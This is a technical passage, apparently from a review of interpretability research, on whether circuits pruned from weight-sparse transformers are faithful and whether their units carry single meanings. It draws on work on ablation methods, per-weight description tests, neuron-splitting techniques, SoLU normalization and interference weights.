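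Drori prevented this by freezing normalization, which means dividing by the stream's size in the full model on the same input. In the example, the signal would then fall to 0.05. With frozen normalization, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, but they were not consistently more faithful. Freezing improved performance on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels and worsened it in the model with 1,024. Drori found this surprising and suggests that the pruning settings may have been lucky for one model and unlucky for the other.

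The calibration step used by Gao and colleagues may leave a similar loophole, because rescaling the output scores can also strengthen a weak signal.

This matters when comparing dense and sparse models. In Zhang's experiments, freezing normalization reduced the accuracy of label-trained circuits by 22.6 percentage points in a dense vision transformer, but by only 11.3 points in one with 90% of its weights removed. For the main comparison, Zhang divided by the larger of the full model's size and the circuit's, so that normalization could not amplify the remaining signal. Zhang also compared circuits that reproduced their models' decisions equally well.

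Under these conditions, the dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of its nodes on average, and the sparse models' circuits contained 15.6% to 15.9%. The sparse circuits had about three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. So circuits can have far fewer weights without using fewer nodes.

These networks were pruned after training, so the result does not contradict Gao and colleagues. Zhang hypothesizes that training with sparse weights can organize the computation around sparsity, whereas pruning a trained network only removes weights from an existing computation.

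### Replacing units with zeros or averages

Gao and colleagues set removed units to their average activation, but Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later wrote that using averages might have been more faithful, although the "he" or "she" circuit would then have had about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post, however, reported generally getting smaller circuits with averages.

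Drori's tests therefore don't directly show that the circuits published by Gao and colleagues are unfaithful. But average ablation alone doesn't ensure faithfulness, since Zhang used it and still found circuits that solved a nonsense task and relied on normalization.

The replacement value affects which units a circuit needs. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* summarizes this problem as "The ablation determines the task." If a unit's activation is always 5 and later layers rely on that constant, setting it to zero causes errors, so the circuit has to include the unit. Average ablation leaves the activation at 5, so the circuit can omit the unit.

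Other replacement values can make circuits smaller still. In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) replaced each removed component with the constant that gave the lowest loss. They found smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods did. A circuit may therefore be small because of the replacement values used rather than because the model is simple.

A circuit found with one kind of ablation may also fail under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) replaces the activations on removed connections with activations from an altered version of the prompt. When the researchers switched to average ablation, accuracy on one task fell to zero in two language models but was still 92% in a third.

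### Deleting the circuit

Gao and colleagues argue that average ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for units chosen at random. But pruning searches for sets of units whose removal keeps the loss low, so it may find the rare cases where unusual activations help.

The necessity test, which deletes only the circuit, is harder to pass by accident, because the pruning search never optimizes for it and deleting irrelevant units would do little harm. Deleting the circuits raises the loss sharply, and deleting larger circuits raises it slightly more.

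Still, the test shows that the model needs the units, but not that they work the same way in the full model as in the circuit. Deleting the value channels in Drori's "he" or "she" circuit would presumably harm the full model too, even though the circuit omits the attention pattern. The test also provides little evidence about polysemanticity, since deleting a unit can harm one task whether or not the unit has other roles.

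More selective tests are more informative. Sheng and Fu compared circuits for proofs that use one logical rule with circuits for proofs that combine several. In a sparse model, they removed the units that appeared only in the circuits for multi-rule proofs. Accuracy fell on those proofs but stayed largely the same on single-rule proofs.

Zhang tested circuits by restoring weights instead of deleting units. Removing 70% of a vision transformer's weights without further training harmed its performance on some classes more than others. Restoring the missing weights in a class's own circuit, identified in the dense model, reversed 93% of the damage. Restoring the same number of weights from other circuits or random units reversed at most 42%. This is good evidence that carefully extracted circuits contain much of what a decision depends on.

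Drori also ranked units by how much the loss rose when each was removed from the full model. The circuits contained few of the 20 highest-ranked units. Drori was reluctant to treat this as a failure, because many of the missing units had dense activations with no clear meaning and might only keep other activations in their normal range.

### Causal scrubbing and adversarial ablation

Gao and colleagues accept that full confidence in their circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. It treats an explanation as a claim about which activations researchers can swap without changing the model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues describe two requirements:

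- Activations that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable. If a channel represents "inside a double-quoted string", its activation from one such string should work in another.
- Units that are supposedly irrelevant must be replaceable with any activation they have elsewhere in the training text, not just their average.

Swapping in real activations should also make normalization amplify the residual stream less, because the stream keeps more of its usual size. The circuits of Gao and colleagues meet the first requirement for only some tasks, and in early results the second was much harder to meet than average ablation. Drori suspects that causal scrubbing may be too strict.

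Causal scrubbing could reveal a polysemantic unit. Suppose a unit is explained as a detector of opening quotes, but it also responds to `while`. Under that explanation, its activation on a `while` line means "no quote", so swapping that activation into other unquoted text should change nothing. If the swap makes the model predict a closing quote, the explanation is wrong. The test can find this error only if the swapped activations come from varied enough text.

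A commenter on Drori's post proposed also testing the circuit with only some of the units outside it removed. Suppose unit A adds 3 to the correct answer's score and unit B subtracts 3, so together they have no effect. A circuit that keeps A and removes B gains 3 points that the full model doesn't have. Putting B back removes this advantage and shows that the circuit depended on B's absence.

The units to remove can be chosen at random or by an adversarial search for the set that raises the loss most. The commenter recommends using the same set for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise the search could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. This method should also remove the need to freeze normalization.

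### How pruning can hide a unit's other meanings

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. Drori proposes next developing a more faithful pruning method and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Some of the evidence from Gao and colleagues avoids the problem. For example, they successfully predicted how the full model would fail at counting brackets.

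The evidence about superposition is more vulnerable, because pruning can remove a unit's other meanings. Suppose the neuron that responds to both opening quotes and `while` reads them from separate channels. If the string-closing circuit leaves out the `while` channel, pruning fixes that channel at its average on every input. The neuron then responds only to quotes in the pruned model, even on text full of `while` loops, so it looks monosemantic there although it still responds to both in the full model.

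The circuits that Gao and colleagues published leave out many connections of this kind. The simplified bracket circuit has four edges, but its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The seven channels in the variable-type circuit have 100. Many of these connections may have little effect or only pass the same feature on to other units, but any incoming connection could bring in another feature. To find out whether any do, researchers have to examine the units in the full model on many kinds of text, as *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* does for individual weights.

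## Does a sparse unit keep one meaning across all inputs?

Some units in weight-sparse transformers keep one meaning on every kind of text, but others don't. In context-dependent reuse, a unit represents one feature in one kind of input and an unrelated feature in another, and later layers use the context to distinguish them. This reuse is easy to miss when studying circuits found for a single task.

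*Spectral Superposition* calls this incidental interference. Its example is a model that uses the same dimensions for marine biology and abstract algebra, which almost never appear in the same text. The two subjects are conceptually independent, so the shared dimensions don't indicate a relationship between them.

### One neuron in two contexts

Suppose a small network reads Python files. Feature a is an unclosed bracket, which occurs only in code, and feature b is a question word, which occurs only in comments. A context flag c is 1 in code and 0 in comments. The network needs an output y_a that favours a closing bracket when a is present, and an output y_b that favours a question mark when b is present. One shared neuron, h, is enough for both:

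h = ReLU(a + b)

y_a = ReLU(h + c − 1)

y_b = ReLU(h − c)

| Input | a | b | c | h | y_a | y_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with an unclosed bracket | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Comment with a question word | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other comments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shared neuron has the same activation for both features, so h alone cannot distinguish them. With the flag c, the network makes no errors, but if an unclosed bracket appeared with c = 0, the network would favour a question mark. Researchers could look for this reuse by changing the context while holding h fixed and checking whether later layers respond as if the other feature were present.

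The shared version has one middle neuron, six weights and a bias. Separate paths for the two features would need two middle neurons but only four weights and no bias. The difference in weights grows with the number of later neurons that use the features. If ten neurons use each feature, sharing takes 42 weights, compared with 22 for separate paths. A limit on nonzero weights should therefore discourage sharing, especially in a wide network with neurons to spare.

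This calculation assumes that the network must use some of its weights for the flag's connections. If another part of the network already rules out question marks in code and closing brackets in comments, the output neurons don't need the flag. Sharing then takes the same four weights as separate paths and uses one fewer neuron, so the limit on weights doesn't discourage it.

### One concept with several uses

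A unit that takes part in several tasks may still have only one meaning. In a sparse model trained to match a dense one, Gao and colleagues found a residual channel that is strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`. All three kinds of line should end in a colon, so the channel has one meaning if the feature is "this line needs a colon".

Weight sparsity should favour sharing a neuron between inputs that lead to the same output, because sharing uses fewer weights. For two such inputs, a shared neuron needs three weights (two incoming and one outgoing), while separate neurons need four.

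Image classifiers raise the same problem, since a channel that matters for several breeds of dog may detect something all dogs have in common. To distinguish this from polysemanticity, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measure how much each channel in the previous layer contributes to the channel, on average, for each class of image. They count a channel as polysemantic if the contributions for two classes have a cosine similarity below 0.5. In the classifier ResNet-50, one channel responded to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.47.

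In the bracket example, a and b arrive through different connections, so their contributions have a similarity of zero and the test would correctly classify h as polysemantic. But it might also classify the colon channel as polysemantic, since `if` and `while` are different tokens and may also arrive through different connections. The test shows whether a unit has different sources of input, which is only indirect evidence that it has different meanings.

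Conversely, a neuron that detects a single word may seem to have several meanings because the word does. A neuron that detects "bank" responds in texts about rivers and in texts about money, so a list of its strongest examples may look like two unrelated topics. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 that detect a particular word form do not distinguish between its senses, and only 0.1% are selective for one sense. A simple classifier identified the intended sense with 41.9% accuracy, near chance, when it used activations from neurons that do not distinguish senses, and with 91.1% accuracy when it used sense-selective neurons. The paper concludes that measures of polysemanticity mostly pick out neurons that detect a single word.

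Later layers still have to use context to determine the sense of "bank", much as they use the flag in the bracket example. Here, though, sharing a neuron can save weights, because one set of incoming connections detects the word for both senses. Weight sparsity may therefore favor keeping such neurons, even if they look polysemantic.

### Units on the full range of text

Gao and colleagues checked the string-closing circuit and found that only some of its units had a single meaning on all training text. They also randomly sampled residual channels, excluding dead ones, and displayed text from the top and bottom 5% of each channel's activations. They describe these channels as "somewhat interpretable". Looking only at text from the extremes is a lenient test of whether a channel has one meaning, because secondary features often produce only weaker activations, as the toy models showed.

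Gao and colleagues counted all the connections between the units in their three simplified circuits and the rest of the network. The number of connections gives a rough idea of how much else a unit might do outside its circuit.

| Units | Number of units | Total connections | Average per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| String-closing circuit | 4 | 41 | 10 |
| Bracket-counting circuit | 6 | 283 | 47 |
| Units left out of the simplified bracket circuit | 59 | 1,217 | 21 |
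| Variable-type circuit | 7 | 100 | 14 |

Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand the string-closing circuit without data from the task, but think this would be difficult for the bracket circuit. However, a unit with more connections does not necessarily have more meanings.

Some concepts in these circuits are still spread over units that also take part in other tasks. Such a unit could represent the same concept in each task, as the colon channel does, but Gao and colleagues list this overlap as a limitation under the heading "Polysemantic features". They don't report what fraction of units are polysemantic, so the best available numbers come from a study of weights.

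### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters. They sampled nonzero weights from MLP layers, set each to zero in turn, and recorded how much the model's predictions changed at every token. They gave the most affected passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that returns true or false for a position in the text. For one weight in the model from Gao and colleagues, the function checks whether the current token is `import` or `from`.

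To score a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the description applies, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. They call this fraction recovery. They then restored the weight only where the description does not apply, and call the fraction repaired inverse. A good description has high recovery and low inverse:

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the description applies leaves the loss 0.0001 above normal, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.0008 above normal, inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery (0.9) and one minus inverse (0.8), which is 0.8.

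Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call a weight interpretable if its best description scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions. The second condition excludes descriptions that cover nearly the whole text, which would have high recovery but explain nothing. A random choice of positions would score at most about 0.5. The `import` and `from` description had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

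Descriptions can also fit the text they came from by accident, so the researchers rescored each one on new text. Their strictest measure, the robust rate, required the average score over ten separate samples to reach 0.75 and be clearly distinguishable from noise. They compared the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, Drori's sparse and dense story models, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model.

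| Model | Original text | One new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the share of weights in sparse models that have a single short description, which doesn't match any column of these results. Each end of the range lies between the rates for one new sample (17.2% and 35.3%) and the robust rates (9.6% and 15.0%). The range can't include the zero weights, which alone make up about 98% or 99% of each sparse model. The mismatch may come from different settings, since the pass rate depends heavily on the language model that writes the descriptions. The robust rates are safer to use because they require a description to work reliably on new text.

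By this measure, weights in the sparse models are much more likely to have a simple description than weights in the dense models. The ordering stayed the same when the researchers changed the threshold, the number of candidate descriptions or the language model that wrote them. But even in the best model, 85% of nonzero weights failed the robust test. About three quarters of the sparse models' more important weights also failed, counting as important those whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001.

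Part of the gap could come from measurement noise. Dense models have few weights that matter much individually, which makes descriptions harder to find and score. When the researchers changed the text sample, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m. But the sparse models still did better among weights with effects of similar size, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The Pythia-70m sample contained no weights with large effects, so this comparison provides little evidence about that model's important weights.

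Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that zero weights are trivial to interpret, so the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. This is almost entirely due to the number of zeros and is not evidence about whether features share units.

### Why a failed description doesn't prove polysemanticity

A weight can fail the test because its single meaning is hard to express. The Python functions can check nearby tokens, but they can't easily track the state of a program or recognize that a phrase refers to a person. One weight in the string-closing circuit keeps the model from predicting a closing quote too early, so its effect depends on whether a string is open. When the functions could check only the current token, the best description of this weight scored −0.98, a clear failure. The score rose to 0.83, a pass, when the functions could look back up to eight tokens.

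The language model can also fail to find a description that would work. Changing the language model changed the pass rate by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger models found more working descriptions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore treat their results as a lower bound on the number of interpretable weights. The 85% of weights that failed are unexplained, but some may have only one meaning.

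Passing the test doesn't prove that a weight has only one meaning, either. Some descriptions are lists of tokens, such as "th", "ode" and "b", with no obvious common property. Such a list may predict exactly when a weight matters even if it combines several unrelated features.

A more serious problem is that a neuron can be polysemantic even if all its weights have simple descriptions. In the bracket example, each of the six weights matters for only one of the two features:

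| Weight | When removing it causes an error |
|---|---|
| a to h | a is present |
| b to h | b is present |
| h to y_a | a is present |
| h to y_b | b is present |
| c to y_a | a is present |
| c to y_b | a is present |

Even if all six weights passed the test, for an interpretability rate of 100%, h would still carry two unrelated features. The features share a neuron but no weights, so this network lacks the weight sharing that Chrisman and colleagues call circuit superposition. Per-weight results therefore do not measure the percentage of neurons with one meaning.

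Researchers have to consider a neuron's weights together to learn about the neuron. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this for a neuron that responds mostly to numbers in Gao and colleagues' model. Its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, several of which concern numbers with one, two or three digits. These descriptions cover narrower parts of one broad meaning, so the neuron looks fairly monosemantic.

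A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 incoming weights. Among the 20 with the largest effects, six raise its activation on speech verbs, and three lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed". Others respond to punctuation, modal verbs or particular words. Most of these seem to help the neuron distinguish speech verbs from similar words. But the remaining 66 weights had effects too small to measure reliably, so the neuron may also have weaker secondary meanings.

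### Separating meanings by their inputs

If a neuron's features arrive through different connections, researchers can separate them by checking which connections are active. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, used this approach on image classifiers. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most and calculated how much every neuron in the previous layer contributed. The contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *k* is

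Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

where A is a neuron's activation and the second factor is how fast neuron *k*'s activation changes with neuron *i*'s. They then sorted the images into groups with similar contributions and treated each group as a separate "virtual" neuron. In the bracket example, the contributions from the two input lines would be (1, 0) for an unclosed bracket and (0, 1) for a question word, so the method would separate the two features perfectly.

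In ResNet-50, PURE split one neuron into "lipstick" and "boar". Dreyer and colleagues used the pretrained image model CLIP to check whether images in the same group had similar embeddings. PURE produced clearer groups than an earlier method that compared activations across the neuron's own layer. Those activations reflect everything in the image, including objects unrelated to the neuron.

They also used CLIP to estimate how common polysemantic neurons are. Sorting a neuron's images into two groups made the groups noticeably more coherent for a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in the layer they studied. The improvement was smaller for most neurons, which suggests they were already fairly monosemantic. But CLIP compares how images look, so it can separate images that a neuron responds to in the same way. One neuron seemed to detect triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but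 CLIP put the windmills and dogs in different groups.

PURE can also miss weaker secondary features because it examines only the strongest activations. Researchers have to choose the number of groups, and two were too few for some neurons that appeared to have three meanings. The virtual neurons are only labels for the original neuron's activations, so researchers cannot change one without changing the others.

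Hesse and colleagues addressed this last problem by giving each of the two meanings a real channel. They made two copies of a polysemantic channel and removed from each copy the connections that mainly served the other meaning. A third channel subtracts the connections that both copies retain, so the total is unchanged. Across the polysemantic channels they found, the first copy's activation averaged 114% of the original channel's on images with its own meaning and −9% on images with the other. The method requires labelled images, and they tested it only on channels with two meanings.

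*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that divides a unit's incoming weights without labels. It groups the unit's contributions much as PURE does, but uses the data to determine the number of groups, and creates a subunit for each group. If one group clearly depends most on an input, its subunit gets the whole weight from that input. Otherwise, all the subunits get equal shares. The subunits' weights always add up to the original weight, so adding their outputs reproduces the original unit exactly.

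Bağcı and colleagues tested this on DINOv2, a pretrained image model. They scored how similar the images that most activate each unit are to one another. The score rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the subunits, while classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Dividing one broad concept into narrower ones would also raise the score, so the increase does not by itself prove that the original units combined unrelated meanings. The researchers note that different units may produce subunits for the same concept, and that the subunits' activations are not sparse.

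Kong and colleagues give each part of a split neuron its own ReLU, but Bağcı and colleagues add the parts back together before any nonlinearity, so later layers still receive one combined number. Their split makes the neuron's meanings easier to inspect, but the original network still uses one unit for all of them.

Sparse weights should make this kind of analysis easier, since a neuron with ten incoming connections has only ten contributions to compare. But the method works only if different features arrive through different connections. If an unclosed bracket and a question word already shared a channel in the previous layer, they would reach h through the same weight and make identical contributions, so looking one layer back would not separate them.

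## Where else can features share capacity when connections are few?

Two features can share a unit even in the same context if they activate it with opposite signs or at different strengths. They can also share capacity across layers, through small activations that normalization later amplifies, and through the weights. Gao and colleagues found channels in their sparse transformers that carry information in their sign and strength, and they checked two channels for sharing across layers. The evidence for sharing through small activations and through weights comes from dense models.

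### Opposite signs

The last channel in the string-closing circuit is positive inside double-quoted strings and negative inside single-quoted ones. This path can carry both signs because attention values and residual channels can be negative, and the limit on activations keeps the values furthest from zero, whatever their sign. MLP neurons can output negative values only down to about −0.17, the minimum of their activation function, a smooth relative of ReLU called GELU.

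The channel could represent one feature, quote type, with two values, or two features in opposite directions. Research on sparse autoencoders supports both descriptions. Many sparse autoencoders allow only positive activations, so opposite concepts need separate entries in their dictionary of features. *AbsTopK* (2025) drops this restriction, so one entry can represent both ends of a contrast. This version did better than two standard kinds on probing and steering tasks across four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same change as effectively doubling the dictionary's capacity without adding parameters, which amounts to counting two features per entry.

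The geometry is the same whether we count one feature or two, so the channel's activations alone cannot show which count is right. It seems more natural to count one feature when the two alternatives exclude each other and are answers to the same question. A string has only one type of enclosing quote, so the channel never has to represent both types at once. If negative values marked `for` loops instead, the channel would clearly be polysemantic.

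Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of the sign. In a sparse model trained to match a dense one, they moved a quote-type channel's activation from its value for a double-quoted string towards its value for a single-quoted one. When they translated this change into the dense model's activations, the dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. So the sign encodes the quote type, although this doesn't settle whether to count one feature or two.

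Scarce weights can encourage this kind of sharing. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives the example of a network that must multiply each of two features by two. If the features have opposite signs on one unit, a single weight of 2 doubles both. In the string-closing circuit, the attention head likewise carries both quote types with one value weight and one output weight, where separate channels would need two of each. The earlier argument that sharing a unit saves no weights therefore fails when two features need the same treatment and rarely occur together.

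Researchers can detect unrelated features with opposite signs by comparing the text that produces a channel's most positive and most negative values. If the two features can occur together, they should cancel, and the model should then behave as if neither were present. Descriptions that cover only one sign are incomplete. For example, Gao and colleagues describe the channel for lines that need a colon only by its strongly negative values, which leaves open what its positive values represent.

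### Different strengths

In the bracket circuit, an attention head turns the three levels of the nesting-depth channel into a yes-or-no answer. The head has an attention sink, an extra term that absorbs attention without contributing a value. If there is only one token to attend to, it gets 0.7% of the attention when its score is 5 below the sink's and 99.3% when its score is 5 above. The depth channel pushes the score above the sink only in nested lists, so the head writes almost nothing elsewhere.

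Gao and colleagues treat the levels as stronger and weaker activations of one feature. That is reasonable here, because the levels form a natural order. But strength can also separate unrelated features. Suppose features A and B are either absent (0) or present (1), and a unit computes h = A + 2B. Two later neurons can then recover both:

y_B = ReLU(h − 1) − ReLU(h − 2)

y_A = h − 2y_B

| A | B | h | ReLU(h − 1) | ReLU(h − 2) | y_B | y_A |
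|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unlike features with opposite signs, A and B can occur together without an error. But the scheme needs features of fixed strength, since A at twice its usual strength looks exactly like B. If the output for A can read h directly, the scheme also takes nine weights and two biases, compared with four weights for separate units, so a limit on weights should discourage it. By contrast, one channel can pass on all the levels of an ordered quantity, such as nesting depth, with a single weight.

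Gao and colleagues tested how much information their circuits carry in the strength of activations by allowing each unit only two values, ℓ and r. A unit outputs ℓ if its activation is below the midpoint between the two, and r otherwise. To choose starting values, they tried thresholds a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the unit's observed range. For each threshold, they set ℓ and r to the average activations below and above it, and they kept the pair that harmed performance least. They then trained the circuit while gradually turning each unit's response into a sharp step.

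All the circuits started with the same task loss, so a higher loss afterwards means the restriction did more damage. The circuits could still do many of the tasks. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, the restriction generally did less damage in larger models. With total model size fixed, it did more damage when weights were sparser, even though sparser weights made circuits smaller. The data are too noisy to firmly establish either trend.

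If sparser weights do make models less tolerant of the restriction, one explanation is that having few connections may cause a network to send several levels through one channel. Another is that sparser models have smaller circuits, so fewer units can compensate when the restriction distorts one. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The test also doesn't show whether a unit has one meaning. The bracket task only requires telling flat lists from nested ones, so two levels might be enough for it even though the depth channel has three. Conversely, a unit can fail the test and still be understandable. Gao and colleagues found attention key channels whose values grow steadily through the text, apparently so that the head attends more to recent tokens.

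A better test for unrelated features would sample text from every level of a unit's activation. Gao and colleagues did this for the last channel of the string-closing circuit, using levels from the most extreme 0.1% to the middle of the range, but they didn't do it for their randomly chosen channels.

### Contributions from several layers

A residual channel holds the sum of what different layers write to it, so the sum can have a clear meaning even if the individual contributions do not. In a simple case of cross-layer superposition, one layer writes A + B to a channel and the next writes A − B. The total is 2A, which represents only feature A, although each contribution depends on both features.

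It also shows why Gao and colleagues warn against rescaling units to simplify a circuit. If researchers delete the second contribution and double the first, the channel holds 2A + 2B, which is correct whenever B is absent. If the task's prompts never contain B, the simplified circuit looks perfect and the first unit seems to represent only A.

Gao and colleagues faced this problem with channel 1249, the nesting-depth channel, which receives contributions from attention layers 2 and 3. They wanted to drop layer 3's contribution and strengthen layer 2's. First, they replaced layer 3's contribution with a linear function of layer 2's and measured the loss on general training text. No such function would work in the example above, because the first contribution is 1 whether A or B is present alone, but the second is 1 for A and −1 for B.

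The contributions from layers 2 and 3 were also highly correlated across the training text. One head in layer 3 essentially repeats layer 2's calculation, and another copies its result. Gao and colleagues conclude that cross-layer superposition is unlikely in this channel.

They ran a similar check on channel 1079, which marks nested lists and feeds the last MLP. Setting that MLP's relevant output to zero raised the loss by 0.000269 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), and a linear replacement raised it by 0.000058. They point out that rescaling this channel is equivalent to the step that recalibrates a pruned model's output scores. That step might therefore hide the same kind of sharing in other circuits.

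In both checks, the linear replacement left roughly a fifth of the damage unrepaired. That remainder could come from a slightly nonlinear copy or from another feature. The checks would also succeed if layer 2 wrote two features to a channel and layer 3 copied the mixture, so they are good evidence that the two layers' contributions are largely redundant, but not that either contribution has only one meaning. They also cover only two channels in one model, so they cannot show how common cross-layer superposition is.

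### Small activations restored by normalization

An earlier attempt to make neurons monosemantic shows how normalization can help features share them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in transformers' MLPs to

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest numbers most of the total. Multiplying neurons' activations by these shares preserves a large activation on one neuron but shrinks a pattern spread over several. This should push features onto single neurons.

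The change made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a normalization step after the activation function restored their performance and preserved much of the apparent gain in interpretability. When evaluators looked at the text that most strongly activated each neuron, they found a plausible single meaning for about 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the improvement was smaller, from 33% to 42%.

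Elhage and colleagues suspect that a normalization step, LayerNorm, restored performance partly by letting superposition back in. LayerNorm subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes any overall shrinkage of the activations.

| Feature | Activations before SoLU | Largest activation after SoLU | Largest activation after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one neuron | 4, then seven zeros | 3.55 | 2.65 |
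| Spread over four neurons | 1, 1, 1, 1, then four zeros | 0.18 | 1.00 |

After SoLU, the spread feature's largest activation is about one-nineteenth the size of the other feature's, so researchers who look only at strong activations would probably miss it. After LayerNorm, the difference is less than threefold, and the two lists of activations have the same overall magnitude. Later layers can therefore still use the spread feature when no stronger feature is present.

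Elhage and colleagues looked for such features by comparing text at several levels of activation before and after LayerNorm. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. One researcher sorted around a thousand examples by whether they fitted this meaning. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before. The sorting was informal, and the researcher knew which stage each example came from, but the result is what one would expect if LayerNorm had amplified hidden features. The recovery in performance is weaker evidence, because LayerNorm can also make training easier.

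The researchers later became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, especially when the training method encourages those activations to look clean. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, similarly conclude that soft activation sparsity can mask polysemantic neurons without removing them.

The sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues offer some protection against this problem. They also normalize the residual stream, but each layer then keeps only the quarter of the values furthest from zero. This limit sets weaker values to zero, so later scaling cannot restore them as it can the activations that SoLU shrinks. But the limit sets no minimum strength. With 2,048 channels, a layer reads up to 512, so weak values can still get through when few channels are strongly active. The limit also doesn't apply to the residual stream itself,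 so a value that one layer ignores remains available to the next.

Gao and colleagues do not report a version of the SoLU test. Such a test would compare weak activations before and after normalization to check whether they carry unrelated features. Training a weight-sparse model without normalization would be a more direct test, because small features would then have to influence later layers at their original size.

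### Interference weights

When features share units, the connections between them also interfere. Researchers describe these connections with virtual weights, which give the total direct effect of one feature on another through the units between them. For the two-feature network with W = (1, −1), the virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW:

| | To output 1 | To output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From feature 1 | 1 | −1 |
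| From feature 2 | −1 | 1 |

The two positive virtual weights connect each feature to its own output, and the two negative ones are interference weights. When only one feature is present, removing the negative weights changes nothing, because ReLU already sets the negative output to zero. When both features are present, removing the negative weights would let the network return both correctly. But the network cannot remove only the negative weights, because all four virtual weights come from the same two real ones.

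Interference weights can mislead anyone trying to understand a network from its connections, because a large virtual weight may have no useful function. Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units from different random starting points. The useful virtual weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex model with 128 features and 16 hidden units, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not separate them. Olah and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary.

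In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the MLP using more interpretable features. They then calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The transformer's 2.9 million parameters expanded into about 331 million virtual weights.

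They scored these weights in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when a weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a virtual weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

½w² × the average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activation at the start of the connection and p is the probability that the model gives the token. With s = 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.01% has an effectiveness of about 0.00045. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 50% scores 0.125, or about 280 times as much. A large weight can therefore have very little effect.

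One such weight appeared when the model was completing "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to an output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The weight could therefore only make predictions worse, but other parts of the model mostly cancelled it. Its effectiveness was about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from the same token.

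Many of the model's virtual weights have little effect on its loss. Removing the 70% with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by about 0.01 nats per token, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Harmful weights were common but mostly weak. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, their combined harm was about one-thirteenth of the helpful weights' combined benefit.

Even so, the network remained complex without the interference. About 48% of the sampled weights helped on average, though many of these effects were tiny. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take only 2.4% of the virtual weights, but that is still about eight million weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters. They suspect that better features would give a sparser description. Some of the transcoder's features are polysemantic, which may account for part of the remaining complexity.

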